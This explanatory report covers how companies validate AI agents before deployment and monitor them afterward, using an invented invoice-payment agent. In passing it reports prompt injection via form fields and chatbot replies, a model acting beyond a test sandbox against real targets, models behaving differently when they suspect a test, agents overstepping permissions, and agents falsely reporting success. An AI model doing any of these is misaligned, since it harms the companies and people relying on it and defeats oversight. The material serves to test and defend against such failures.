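# Validating AI Agents Before Deployment and Monitoring Them in Operation: What Governance Frameworks Require of Companies and Where They Fall Short

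## What are companies being asked to validate and monitor?

An AI agent is a software system that uses a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce language) to plan several steps towards a goal and carry them out by operating other software. Companies use agents to answer customers, screen job applicants, write code and process invoices. An agent's mistakes can affect a live database or a bank account, so a company needs to check that the agent is fit for its job and stays fit. Validation means gathering evidence of this before deployment, and monitoring means measuring the agent's behaviour and effects afterwards. Many companies are not ready to do either. In a guide for executives, the consultancy Deloitte reports that 74% of companies plan to deploy agents, but only 21% have governance mature enough to do so.

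Under one proposal, a company would validate each agent twice, as a prototype and again before it goes into production, and then monitor only the agents whose errors would matter most. Judging this proposal requires a fairly precise definition of an agent.

### What counts as an agent

The term "AI agent" has no legal definition, according to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a European Commission guidance page on the EU's main AI law. The page does describe broad agreement that, at a minimum, an agent takes in input from its environment and executes actions that may affect that environment. This minimum is so broad that a thermostat nearly meets it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is more specific and gives five traits. An agent breaks a goal into ordered sub-tasks. It calls external tools, such as databases, web browsers and other programs.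 It carries out intermediate steps without waiting for approval of each one. It changes things outside itself, for instance by sending an email or moving money. And it evaluates the results and adjusts its plan. The paper treats tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

The rest of this report uses the invented example of a manufacturer that receives 2,000 supplier invoices a day. An agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and triggers the payment. This job is ordinary. Nannini and colleagues list finance agents that extract data from PDFs, check it against purchase orders, route invoices for approval and trigger payment.

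Suppose an invoice bills for 120 units and the order says 100. A conventional accounting program stops at the mismatch because a programmer wrote that rule. A chatbot could explain the mismatch if a clerk pasted in both documents, and the clerk would then decide what to do. An AI agent looks for the reason itself and acts on what it finds. It could open the correspondence with the supplier, find that a buyer raised the order to 120 last week, and pay the invoice. It could also misread the correspondence and pay by mistake.

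The consultancy Bain names three ways agents differ from the systems companies are used to governing. Agents are probabilistic, so they may process the same invoice differently on a second run. They act on documents that people wrote for other people. And they depend on components the company does not own, such as the underlying model. Because agents act on documents, they may follow instructions that someone has written into one. Artefact's *The Future of Agentic Supervision*, a consultancy's study based on interviews at 14 enterprises, gives a fictional example in which a supplier types an instruction to approve the company into the "company description" box of a form, and the agent that reads the form follows it.

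Machine-learning systems were probabilistic long before agents, as Artefact points out, so Bain slightly overstates the contrast when it writes that software "has always been deterministic". Most agents in companies also combine fixed rules with some freedom. The invoice agent might use the language model to read a PDF and ordinary code to check that the totals agree to the cent. Testers can examine that code in the old way, with one correct output for each input.

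### The parts of an agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the components of an agent. The *model* reads the inputs and chooses what to do next. *Instructions* set out its role and limits in plain language, for example "pay only invoices that match an approved order". *Memory* stores information for later use, such as one supplier's habit of splitting deliveries. *Planning* is the model's trained ability to turn a task into a series of steps. *Tools* are the programs the model can call, here a PDF reader, the order database and a connection to the bank. *Protocols* are standard formats for exchanges with tools and other agents.

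IMDA added two more parts in the May 2026 version, after feedback from more than 60 companies. *Controls* restrict what the other parts can do, through access rights, automatic filters (guardrails), and required human approval. *Logging* records the agent's steps. The full record of one run, from the arrival of an invoice to its payment, is called a trace.

A company that validates an agent is validating all eight parts together. A model developer's published test scores cover only one of them, and do not cover the manufacturer's order database or the wording of its instructions.

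### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA distinguishes two properties that determine most of what an agent can do. The first, action-space, is the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. An agent may be confined to a sandbox (a sealed test environment), or it may have access to the company's internal systems or to external ones. It may be allowed only to read data, or also to change it. Agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard have an especially large action-space, since they can do almost anything a person could do on that computer.

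Autonomy is the extent to which the agent decides for itself when and how to act. It depends on whether the instructions prescribe each step or leave the plan to the agent's judgment, and on how much people take part.

An agent's action-space and its autonomy can vary independently. IMDA gives the example of a software engineering agent. One version can browse the web and modify files but needs a person's approval at each step, so it has a large action-space and little autonomy. Another has more autonomy but a small action-space, because it can search and read any file on its own initiative but cannot write to files or reach external systems. IMDA lists the scope and reversibility of actions as factors in how bad an error would be, and autonomy as a factor in how likely one is.

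IMDA distinguishes four degrees of human involvement. The right-hand column applies them to the invoice agent.

| Degree | What the person does | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | A clerk approves each database change and each payment |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps; can take over or pause the work at any time | The agent reads and matches; a clerk releases every payment |
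| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures | A clerk sees payments above a set amount and invoices the agent could not match |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit afterwards | Payments go out by themselves; a clerk checks some later |

Practitioners say "human in the loop" when a person approves actions before they take effect, and "on the loop" when a person watches and can intervene. For the invoice agent, the big change comes between the second and third rows of the table. In the first two rows, clerks approve 2,000 payments a day, which at one minute each takes 33 hours, or a full working day for four people. A company that bought the agent to save clerks' time will have a strong incentive to move to the lower half of the table.

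IMDA draws on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. IMDA's version has no equivalent of the consultant level, where the agent leads the work but asks the user for expertise and preferences. At the observer level, the user can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. Few companies give all their agents that much autonomy; most agents are not fully autonomous, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks.

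Some schemes attach controls to these levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which covers agents that companies build for themselves, requires more rigorous governance as autonomy rises. That is reasonable, but autonomy is a poor guide on its own. An agent that browses public web pages freely but can't change anything is less risky than one that pays invoices under a fairly strict procedure.

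### From prototype to retirement

No formal standard for the agent lifecycle exists yet, and Artefact says current practice borrows heavily from how companies run ordinary software and machine learning. Microsoft's *Path to production for AI Agents* has five phases: Mobilize, Govern, Prototype, Deploy and Monitor. A slightly different division works better for deciding when to validate, because agents also change and are eventually retired.

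At the *prototype* stage, a small team builds a trial version to see whether the agent can do the task. The manufacturer's team might give it a few hundred old invoices and a copy of the order database, but no access to the bank. At the *industrialisation* stage, engineers rebuild the prototype for use at full scale. They give the agent its own credentials and live connections to the accounting system and the bank, and they add logging, access limits and a way to switch it off. Many of the possible problems with payments can occur only from this stage onward.

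*Operation* begins when the agent handles real invoices. IMDA recommends starting gradually, with experienced users, a restricted set of tools or lower-risk systems. *Change* follows and in practice never stops, because the model's developer releases a new version, somebody edits the instructions, or the company adds a tool. Small edits can have large effects. In another of Artefact's fictional cases, a company rewrites a sales agent's instructions to make its tone more engaging. The agent then stops distinguishing promising customers from lost ones and writes cheerfully to a prospect who has already said no.

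*Retirement* gets the least attention. Artefact advises companies to plan the migration, tell users, archive the traces and check which other systems depend on the agent. For the invoice agent, the most urgent step would be revoking its credentials, because a forgotten agent with a working bank connection is a serious liability.

### Three different jobs

Practitioners often use "supervision" or "oversight" for everything from test suites to an employee who can press a stop button, and Artefact uses "supervision" this broadly. The proposal makes sense only if one distinguishes between these tasks.

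Validation produces evidence about cases that the testers chose. The manufacturer can include a forged invoice, a duplicate and an invoice in the wrong currency, and see how the agent handles them with no money at stake. Monitoring covers the cases that arrive in operation, including those no tester thought of, but by then the payment may have gone out. Human oversight means that a named person has the authority to approve, correct or stop what the agent does. That person may still lack good evidence, as when a clerk approves a payment without opening the invoice. Monitoring can also run without anyone looking at what it records.

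In a working system, these jobs supply information for one another. IMDA suggests recording how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions, since a very low rate may mean that they are rubber-stamping. The clerk's approvals are oversight, and tracking the rejection rate is a way to monitor the clerk. Logging only creates a record, which becomes monitoring only when a person or a program measures something in it and somebody is responsible for responding.

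### The proposal and its two rivals

Under the proposal, every agent passes one validation as a prototype and another at industrialisation. After launch, the company tracks only the agents with the most impact.

The company validates the prototype early so that it can still abandon the project at little cost. IMDA points out that a fixed workflow serves some tasks better than an agent does, and a trial on old invoices is a good way to find out whether this is one of them. Artefact's interviewees all stressed early preparation, because a team that discovers flaws in production often has to rework the entire agent.

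Companies need to validate an agent at industrialisation because the prototype's results do not carry over to a system with new permissions and live data. IMDA asks for tests in conditions as close to production as possible but also warns against giving an agent early access to tools that affect the real world, and a prototype can hardly meet both demands.

The case for selective tracking is that human attention is limited. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "impractical at scale", and a company that divides its attention equally among several hundred agents will monitor them all poorly. The proposal is most defensible if the untracked agents keep their logs and access limits. Nobody would regularly measure or review these agents, but an investigator could still reconstruct what they did.

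Practitioners argue for individual elements of the proposal more often than for the whole package. Artefact comes closest to the whole, recommending "safe-to-fail" sandboxes for experiments and stricter gates for agents entering production. McKinsey's consultants favour tiered approvals alongside an inventory of agents. IMDA tells companies to prioritise monitoring high-risk activities such as payments. It also publishes the case of Dayos, an automation company that sorted its IT support requests by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review before it let an agent handle any. Few of these sources support the word "only" in the proposal, however. Artefact also wants shared records and monitoring standards across all of a company's agents, and Dayos audits a cross-section of even its lowest-risk tickets every two weeks.

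Deloitte's *The role of assurance in an agentic ecosystem* argues that testing at a single point gives limited confidence once agents make thousands of decisions daily. Approving each agent only once, at launch, is simpler and cheaper, and it produces a clear signature from a responsible person, but the approval describes the agent on one day. The best argument for this policy is that firm limits protect a company better than monitoring does. Ajay Ajmera, chief information officer of the manufacturer Rockman Industries, comes close to that view in CIO&Leader's *AI agents will become core, but governance will decide who scales*. He puts strict operating limits first and calls overrides and monitoring "fundamentally reactive", though he also considers them necessary.

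The opposite policy is to monitor every agent continuously. Salesforce, which sells agents, recommends central governance with metrics and audit trails across all the agents a company has deployed. DataRobot's *AI agent governance at scale* similarly argues that manual review works for five agents but breaks down at 500, so controls must cover every agent from one place. Both companies sell products in this market, and Deloitte sells assurance, so their enthusiasm for more oversight deserves some skepticism. Still, programs can record every agent's actions and raise alerts at a scale no review committee could match. Somebody must then deal with the alerts, however, and IMDA warns that it is hard to extract anything meaningful from such voluminous logs.

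The proposal and universal monitoring would both cover the invoice agent, since any sensible ranking would put an agent that pays 2,000 invoices a day near the top. They differ on lower-ranked agents. Artefact describes a fictional in-house legal assistant that only searches internal documents and answers colleagues' questions. Because nobody set its access rights properly, it passes a confidential personnel memo to employees who should not see it. A company that tracked only its most impactful agents might well have left this assistant out.

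## What can testing before deployment prove?

A test of access rights would probably have caught the legal assistant's leak before launch. A tester could have logged in as an ordinary employee, asked about personnel matters and seen the memo. One bad run like this proves that an agent has a fault, but clean runs, however many, show only that failures are probably rarer than some rate on cases like those in the test. For an agent that pays 2,000 invoices a day, showing that the rate is low enough takes far more runs than most people would guess.

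### What to check in the prototype

The manufacturer should first find out whether the task needs an agent. It can run its old invoices through an ordinary rule-based matching program and count how many the program settles without problems. If it settles 85% of them, an agent would have to handle only about 300 invoices a day, and the company would have removed much of the risk before testing any language model.

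The team then tests accuracy on a sample that should cover a whole year, because a batch from one quiet week will contain few credit notes, foreign currencies or bad scans. They compare the agent's decisions with what the clerks did at the time and examine each disagreement by hand, because some of the mistakes will be the clerks'. Professional test-writers also get answers wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, an established customer-service test, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

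The team should also work out the worst thing the agent could plausibly do with the tools it will eventually have. Changing a supplier's stored bank details, for example, is worse than paying one forged invoice, because every later payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account. If the agent never needs to edit bank details, engineers can leave out that permission, which takes much less work than testing for its misuse. A fake bank tool that records requests without moving money will show which actions the prototype attempts.

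### What to check before production

Ordinary software testing covers only part of the second validation. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) maps 262 papers on validation and lists five assumptions of ordinary testing that hold less well for agents: a repeated test gives the same result, evidence about the parts supports claims about the whole, requirements can be written down exactly, test conditions can be held steady, and software that was correct at release stays correct.

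IMDA asks companies to test whether an agent completes its task, whether it follows procedure and seeks approval when it should, whether it calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order, and how it responds to errors and edge cases. Testers need the whole trace to check these things. The invoice agent might pay the correct amount after skipping the search for duplicates, and a tester who looked only at the payment would pass it. Reliability engineers have long thought this way, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also recommends measuring an agent's entire run.

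Ordinary code can check most tool calls. The agent's written reasoning is harder to grade, and IMDA suggests having people or a second language model do it. A second model can grade thousands of traces, but it makes mistakes, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge about the model that judged safety in their study.

Their study is also a good source of robustness tests. They made tools fail at random 20% of the time, reworded each instruction in five ways, and changed the names and formats of data fields. The manufacturer could run the same tests and add a harder case, in which the bank connection breaks just after a payment has gone through, so that an agent that tries again will pay twice.

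IMDA describes a test of permissions for an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company. The consultancy Knovel Engineering used seven user accounts across four areas of the business. Its testers logged in with restricted accounts and worked gradually towards forbidden questions, such as asking for a hotel's revenue while using an account limited to property data. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest.

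Attack tests have to fit the agent's job. Google and several Singapore agencies tested an agent whose task was to examine other companies' chatbots, so they built a malicious chatbot that put harmful instructions in its replies. In some runs the agent followed the instructions and opened arbitrary web addresses. For the invoice agent, the equivalent attack is an instruction hidden in a PDF. If a second agent maintains the supplier records, the testers should also check whether a successful attack on the first can spread to the second, which testing each agent alone would miss.

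### Simulation, shadow running and staged release

Companies have three main ways to make tests realistic without letting an untested agent do damage, and each brings the agent closer to real payments than the last.

In a simulation, the agent works in an artificial copy of its environment, with made-up invoices and a fake bank. Testers can create situations that would be rare or dangerous in real life, but they can't easily create ones they haven't thought of, and generating test cases automatically helps only somewhat. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, generated 1,800 scenarios for finance, banking, insurance and healthcare, and checked them against 125 regulatory requirements. Scenarios built from a structured description of each industry's rules covered 48.3% of the requirements, while those built around invented types of user covered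 33.1%. The structured method's lead over asking a language model for scenarios was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

A simulation also has to be isolated from real systems. The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with live internet access deliberately switched on and the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. An invoice agent does much less dangerous work, so the manufacturer can't use that rate to estimate its own risk. But the incident is a good reason to check that the "test" bank connection isn't the real one.

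In shadow running, the agent works on live cases. It receives the same invoices as the clerks and decides what it would do, but the system records its payment requests without executing them. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent this way at a Vietnamese bank, where it screened new customers for money laundering. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list because a rule for converting names dropped the accents from Vietnamese ones. This was a single small trial, but it illustrates a mundane local fault that no general test of the underlying model would have found.

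Shadow running can't show how an agent handles the consequences of its own actions, because those actions are never carried out. If the agent decides to email a supplier, no email is sent and no reply arrives, so testers can only guess how the rest of the run would have gone. Shadow running is also expensive, since the clerks must keep doing all their old work.

In a staged release, the agent does real work on a small scale. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced coding agents in October 2025 for its own staff only. It limited them to less critical systems and blocked connections to outside tools. Before extending access to other agencies, it built central logging and a route to approved tools. The manufacturer might start with invoices under €500 from long-standing suppliers. A clean record on those would be weak evidence that the agent could handle a €200,000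 invoice from a new supplier, so the manufacturer needs new evidence each time it widens the agent's powers.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the invoice agent handles n test invoices without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. At any higher rate, the agent would have less than a 5% chance of making no mistakes. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the bound is roughly 3/n.

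| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on failures | Bad invoices a day, at 2,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | up to 200 |
| 300 | 1% | up to 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | up to 1 every five days |

A few hundred old invoices are a reasonable test for a prototype, and a team that sees 300 correct results in a row will feel very confident. At 2,000 invoices a day, that result is still compatible with 20 processing errors a day. The true error rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. Lowering the upper bound on the error rate to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 invoices without an error, or 15 days of shadow running at full volume.

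A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 runs. If the team fixes the fault and runs the same 300 invoices again, it can't apply the 3/n rule to the second result, because it has adjusted the agent to those invoices. It needs to test the agent on new invoices to use the rule again.

The bound depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the team runs 30 invoices ten times each, it has 300 runs but only 30 different cases. If the agent treats each invoice the same way every time, the extra runs add no information and the bound is about 10%. Three hundred invoices from one supplier have a similar problem, since they share a layout. The bound also assumes that the test invoices are a random sample of future ones. Fraudsters don't choose invoices at random, and once one forged invoice gets through, they may send a hundred more like it. An average failure rate doesn't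 account for that.

The rule also counts every failure equally. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. A sensible team would therefore make dangerous invoices a much larger share of its tests than they are of its daily volume. It should report those results separately, because including them in the total would distort the overall failure rate.

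### Reliability over repeated attempts

Testers use pass^k to measure the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. An agent with an independent 95% chance of success each time has a pass^8 of 0.95^8, or about 0.66, so it will fail at least once in eight attempts about a third of the time. The more familiar pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which for the same agent is practically 100%. Pass@k is useful for a programmer who can pick the best of eight drafts, but not for judging an agent that makes payments, where every attempt counts.

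Average accuracy also hides whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. A second agent might always succeed on 95% of tasks and always fail on the other 5%. Its average is also 95%, and so is its pass^8. A company can work with this agent fairly easily by finding the kinds of invoice it gets wrong and sending them to a clerk. That doesn't work when failures are random, because they follow no pattern. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on one task. The second agent scores 1, the first scores 0.81, and an agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0.

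The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 airline tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general work with the web and files. Each model attempted each task five times. Over those 24 months, reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. The models generally coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but many remained sensitive to harmless rewording of their instructions, which is a problem for companies whose staff edit those instructions. Recent models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation on the airline tasks, which is a concern for anyone building a payments agent.

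The study used only one software setup per benchmark and predates models such as Claude Fable 5.2. Its samples are also small. By the 3/n rule, an agent that passed all 26 airline tasks could still fail on about 11% of new ones. Published benchmarks can help a company choose a model, but they can't establish that the company's agent rarely fails.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They suggest requiring minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its sandbox. Such minimums would suit the second validation well, provided the company sets them before it sees the results.

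### Why good results may not carry over

Test cases may not resemble real ones. If one invoice in 1,000 is a forgery, a random sample of 300 has about a 74% chance of containing none. A perfect score on such a sample doesn't measure how well the agent handles forgeries.

The environment also changes, for example when suppliers redesign their invoices or the accounting department adopts new codes. This drift makes test results go out of date, which is a large part of the argument for monitoring. Researchers have paid drift little attention. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues mapped, 105 deal mainly with behaviour and only 14 with whether results stay valid over time. One reviewer screened the papers, and the counts do not measure quality, but the imbalance is very large. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the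 US National Institute of Standards and Technology, call pre-deployment tests valuable but inherently limited, because controlled settings leave out the variety of real use. They note that even the most rigorous tests have not always predicted how models perform in the real world.

A newer problem is that models can often recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Newer models from each of the large companies did better than older ones. Because the models were asked to identify tests, the results don't show that they think about tests unprompted, or that they behave differently if they do.

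Anthropic's reviewers examined internal signals from Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety audits and judged that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. For three earlier models, the share was between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the choices changed. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the audits make the model look better or worse than it is.

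In two experiments, some models behaved better when they were told they were being tested or suspected it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and the author calls it very tentative. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that three open-weight models acted unsafely less often in episodes where their reasoning mentioned a possible test. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of those episodes and 39% of the others. Suspicion was less common when the model controlled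 the robot step by step (6% of episodes) than when it gave a single answer (19%).

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and the effect reversed when the stated purpose was wrong. A model may therefore fail a test of something it does properly in real use because it guesses wrongly what the tester wants. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which the effects of test awareness varied in size and direction between models, and another that found small effects at most. *A Calibrated Instrument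 for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that in one case an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

None of these studies tested an agent that does ordinary office work, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to one. An agent that misreads a blurred scan will presumably misread it whether or not it recognises the test. The findings matter more for tests of restraint, such as whether the agent skips the duplicate check to finish sooner or obeys an instruction hidden in a PDF. The results of such tests could overstate or understate the agent's restraint, and the company can't calculate a correction. It can make the tests harder to recognise by using real documents and removing giveaways such as a supplier called "Test Ltd". It can also compare the agent's behaviour in simulation with its behaviour in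 shadow running, which uses live invoices. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the simulation.

### The case for testing anyway

A company that plans to monitor an agent still needs to test it thoroughly before launch, because only testing can find a fault before the agent handles any real payment. Tuan and Sanyal argue that monitoring intervenes only after harm, which is slightly too strong, since a monitor can sometimes stop an agent halfway through a run. Access limits and approval steps also act before any harm, but the company has to test those too.

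Monitoring also depends on earlier tests. IMDA describes pre-deployment testing as a baseline for what follows. During shadow running, the manufacturer can record how often the agent refers an invoice to a clerk, how many tool calls it makes per invoice and how often the clerks disagree with it. If the agent referred 4% of invoices then and refers 9% in its third month of operation, the manufacturer should find out why. It would not know that 9% was unusual without the earlier figure.

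## What does monitoring detect, and what does it miss?

A jump in referrals from 4% to 9% is easy to detect because a program can count referrals without knowing whether the agent's decisions were correct. Wrong payments are harder to count because they usually look like correct ones in the agent's records, and someone has to compare each payment with its order to find the errors. Even a full set of dashboards may therefore not show the agent's error rate.

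### From trace to rollback

A monitoring system begins by recording traces. For each invoice, the manufacturer stores the document, every tool call with its inputs and result, the outcome, and the versions of the model and instructions in use. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a framework by IBM staff, proposes also recording the agent's goals, plans and confidence scores. These help an investigator see what a tool call was for, though a model's stated reasons may not be what produced the action.

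The simplest alerts use fixed thresholds, such as more than 30 tool calls by the agent on one invoice, or two payments to the same supplier within an hour. Thresholds are easy to run and explain, but they only catch problems that somebody anticipated, so an alert for invoices over €10,000 misses a forged one for €9,900.

Anomaly detection looks for runs that differ from normal ones, so nobody has to describe the failure in advance. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes a detector built from successful runs alone. It reads the model's activations (the numbers computed inside the model) at each step, measures their distance from the average for successful runs, and scores each run by its most unusual step. On 660 simulated customer-service runs, the detector had an AUROC of 0.787, meaning a 78.7% chance of ranking a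 random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one. Guessing would score 0.5, and transcript length alone scored 0.64. Most companies can't see the activations because they rent their model over the internet, and a version of the detector that used only the text scored 0.55.

People or a second model also grade a sample of runs, and a program compares running totals with the baseline from shadow running. When one of these methods raises an alert, somebody has to act on it. They can pause the agent, block one type of action or switch the agent off. They can also roll it back to an earlier version if the company kept the old instructions and the developer still offers the old model. Rolling back does not recover money the agent has already sent.

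### Checking an action before it happens

Reading finished traces comes too late to prevent irreversible actions, so the company also needs a program that checks each proposed action against its rules before the action executes. Oswal and Cadeddu write in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) that an authorisation decision must come before the effect, "or it is not a control but a report". Their system also checks a kill switch at every authorisation, so an operator can stop an agent at its next action.

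Ordinary access rights don't account for what an agent has already done. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that many violations lie in a sequence of actions. For example, reading a customer database and sending an external email are each harmless, but doing the first and then the second may leak the data. An agent with both permissions can do this without breaking any access rule.

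The proposed solution is to write "policies on paths". Each policy is a function that calculates the probability that an agent's proposed action would break a rule. Its inputs are the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the proposed action, and a shared record of what the company's other agents have done. The function must always give the same result for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce each decision. Access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

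For the invoice agent, one useful policy would allow a payment only if the trace already contains a search for duplicates. Another would require a clerk's approval for the first payment after the second agent, which maintains supplier records, changes a supplier's bank details. Enforcing this policy requires the shared record, because if the second agent changes the details in the morning and the invoice agent pays the supplier in the afternoon, neither agent's trace looks suspicious on its own.

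Kaptein and colleagues combine the policies' results into the probability that the action breaks at least one of them, 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, where π₁ is the first policy's result. Ten policies that each return 5% give a combined probability of about 40%, which might block an action that no single policy would. The formula also treats the policies as independent, so it exaggerates the risk when several react to the same feature. Most practical rules are simple yes-or-no conditions, which largely avoids this problem. For the rest, the paper sensibly recommends a trial period in which the program logs what it would have blocked without blocking anything.

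The paper contains no experiments, and two of its authors work for Kyvvu, a company developing such a system. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) offers some indirect support. It measured how often agents overstep their permitted limits during tasks with several steps, repeating each task four times. Among tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in 83–86% of runs on average. Behaviour this repeatable is well suited to both tests and rules.

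Whether monitoring prevents harm depends partly on when it checks the agent's actions. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a detector that examines each step after the agent has acted and halts the run before the next one. This can cut short a long chain of errors, but if the faulty step is a payment, the detector halts the run only after the payment has been made.

Checking every action in advance adds delay, and if the checking program fails, the company must either stop all its agents or let them run unchecked. For invoices, stopping is the easy choice because suppliers can wait an hour. An agent that can write and run its own code may also be able to bypass the check, so the invoice agent shouldn't be able to do that. A payment can also satisfy every rule and still be wrong, for example because the agent misread the supplier's correspondence. The company can find that mistake only by comparing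 the payment with the facts later.

### How long a failure can stay hidden

Suppose the agent gets 0.1% of invoices wrong, which is two a day, and clerks review a random 2% of runs, which is 40 a day. Each failure has a 2% chance of being in the sample, so the first one a clerk sees is on average the fiftieth to occur (1/0.02 = 50). At two failures a day, that takes 25 days.

The wait can be longer. The chance that the clerks have seen no failure after 25 days is 0.98^50, or 36%, and after 75 days it is about 5%. These figures assume that the clerks recognise every wrong payment in the sample. If they miss half of them, the average wait doubles to 50 days, during which 100 failures occur.

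Reviewing more invoices would catch failures sooner, but to find the first one within a day on average, the clerks would have to review half of all invoices, and the agent would save them little time. The manufacturer would do better to review all the invoices where a mistake could do the most damage, such as large ones from new suppliers, plus a small random sample. The random sample is a slow way to find failures, but it gives an unbiased estimate of how common they are.

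### How often an alarm is correct

An automatic alarm can examine every run, which removes the delay but introduces false alarms. Suppose an alarm catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags only 1% of good runs. On an average day it produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Good runs | 20 | 1,978 | 1,998 |

If two of 2,000 runs are bad, an alarm that catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones would raise about 22 alerts. Fewer than two of those, or about 9%, would be real. Most would be false because failures are so rare that even 1% of the good runs is about 20 runs. For half the alerts to be real, the alarm could wrongly flag only about one good run in 1,000.

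This alarm would still be very useful. A clerk who checks the 22 invoices it flags each day would find 95% of the failures, compared with 2% from checking 40 invoices at random. But it would be a poor basis for cancelling payments automatically, and a company with 100 such agents would get 2,200 alerts a day.

Real detectors of silent failures are much weaker. Naagarajan and Streif set their detector to flag 10% of good runs. At that setting, 25% of its alerts were correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed, which implies that it caught about 63% of failures. On the invoice agent, a detector like this would each day raise roughly 200 false alarms and catch one or two failures. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review, not replace it.

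False alarms can be much rarer when a monitor looks for a narrow set of problems. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents looks for signs of misalignment, such as scheming, not for ordinary mistakes. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that it covered tens of millions of runs over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. OpenAI says the monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported themselves. But employees can report only what they notice, so nobody knows how many problems both they and the monitor missed.

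### Failures that look like success

An agent can fail and then report that everything went well, whereas software that crashes produces an error message. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and looks for it in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by models from eight families. In 36% of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent ended by claiming to have done something that the database showed it had not done. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 48% for retail, but 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Only one setting in the study allowed such checks, so they may not explain the lower share.

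Companies often ask a second model to judge whether a run succeeded. Advani tested five judge models with several kinds of instructions, and none scored above an AUROC of 0.65, even when given the full specification of the task. The judges tended to rate a run as successful if its closing message was confident. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, a simple program trained on word frequencies found 72% of the false successes, while the best judge found 13%. However, half the program's flags were false alarms, and it needs 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind to work well in a new area. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old, and current models may make fewer of these errors.

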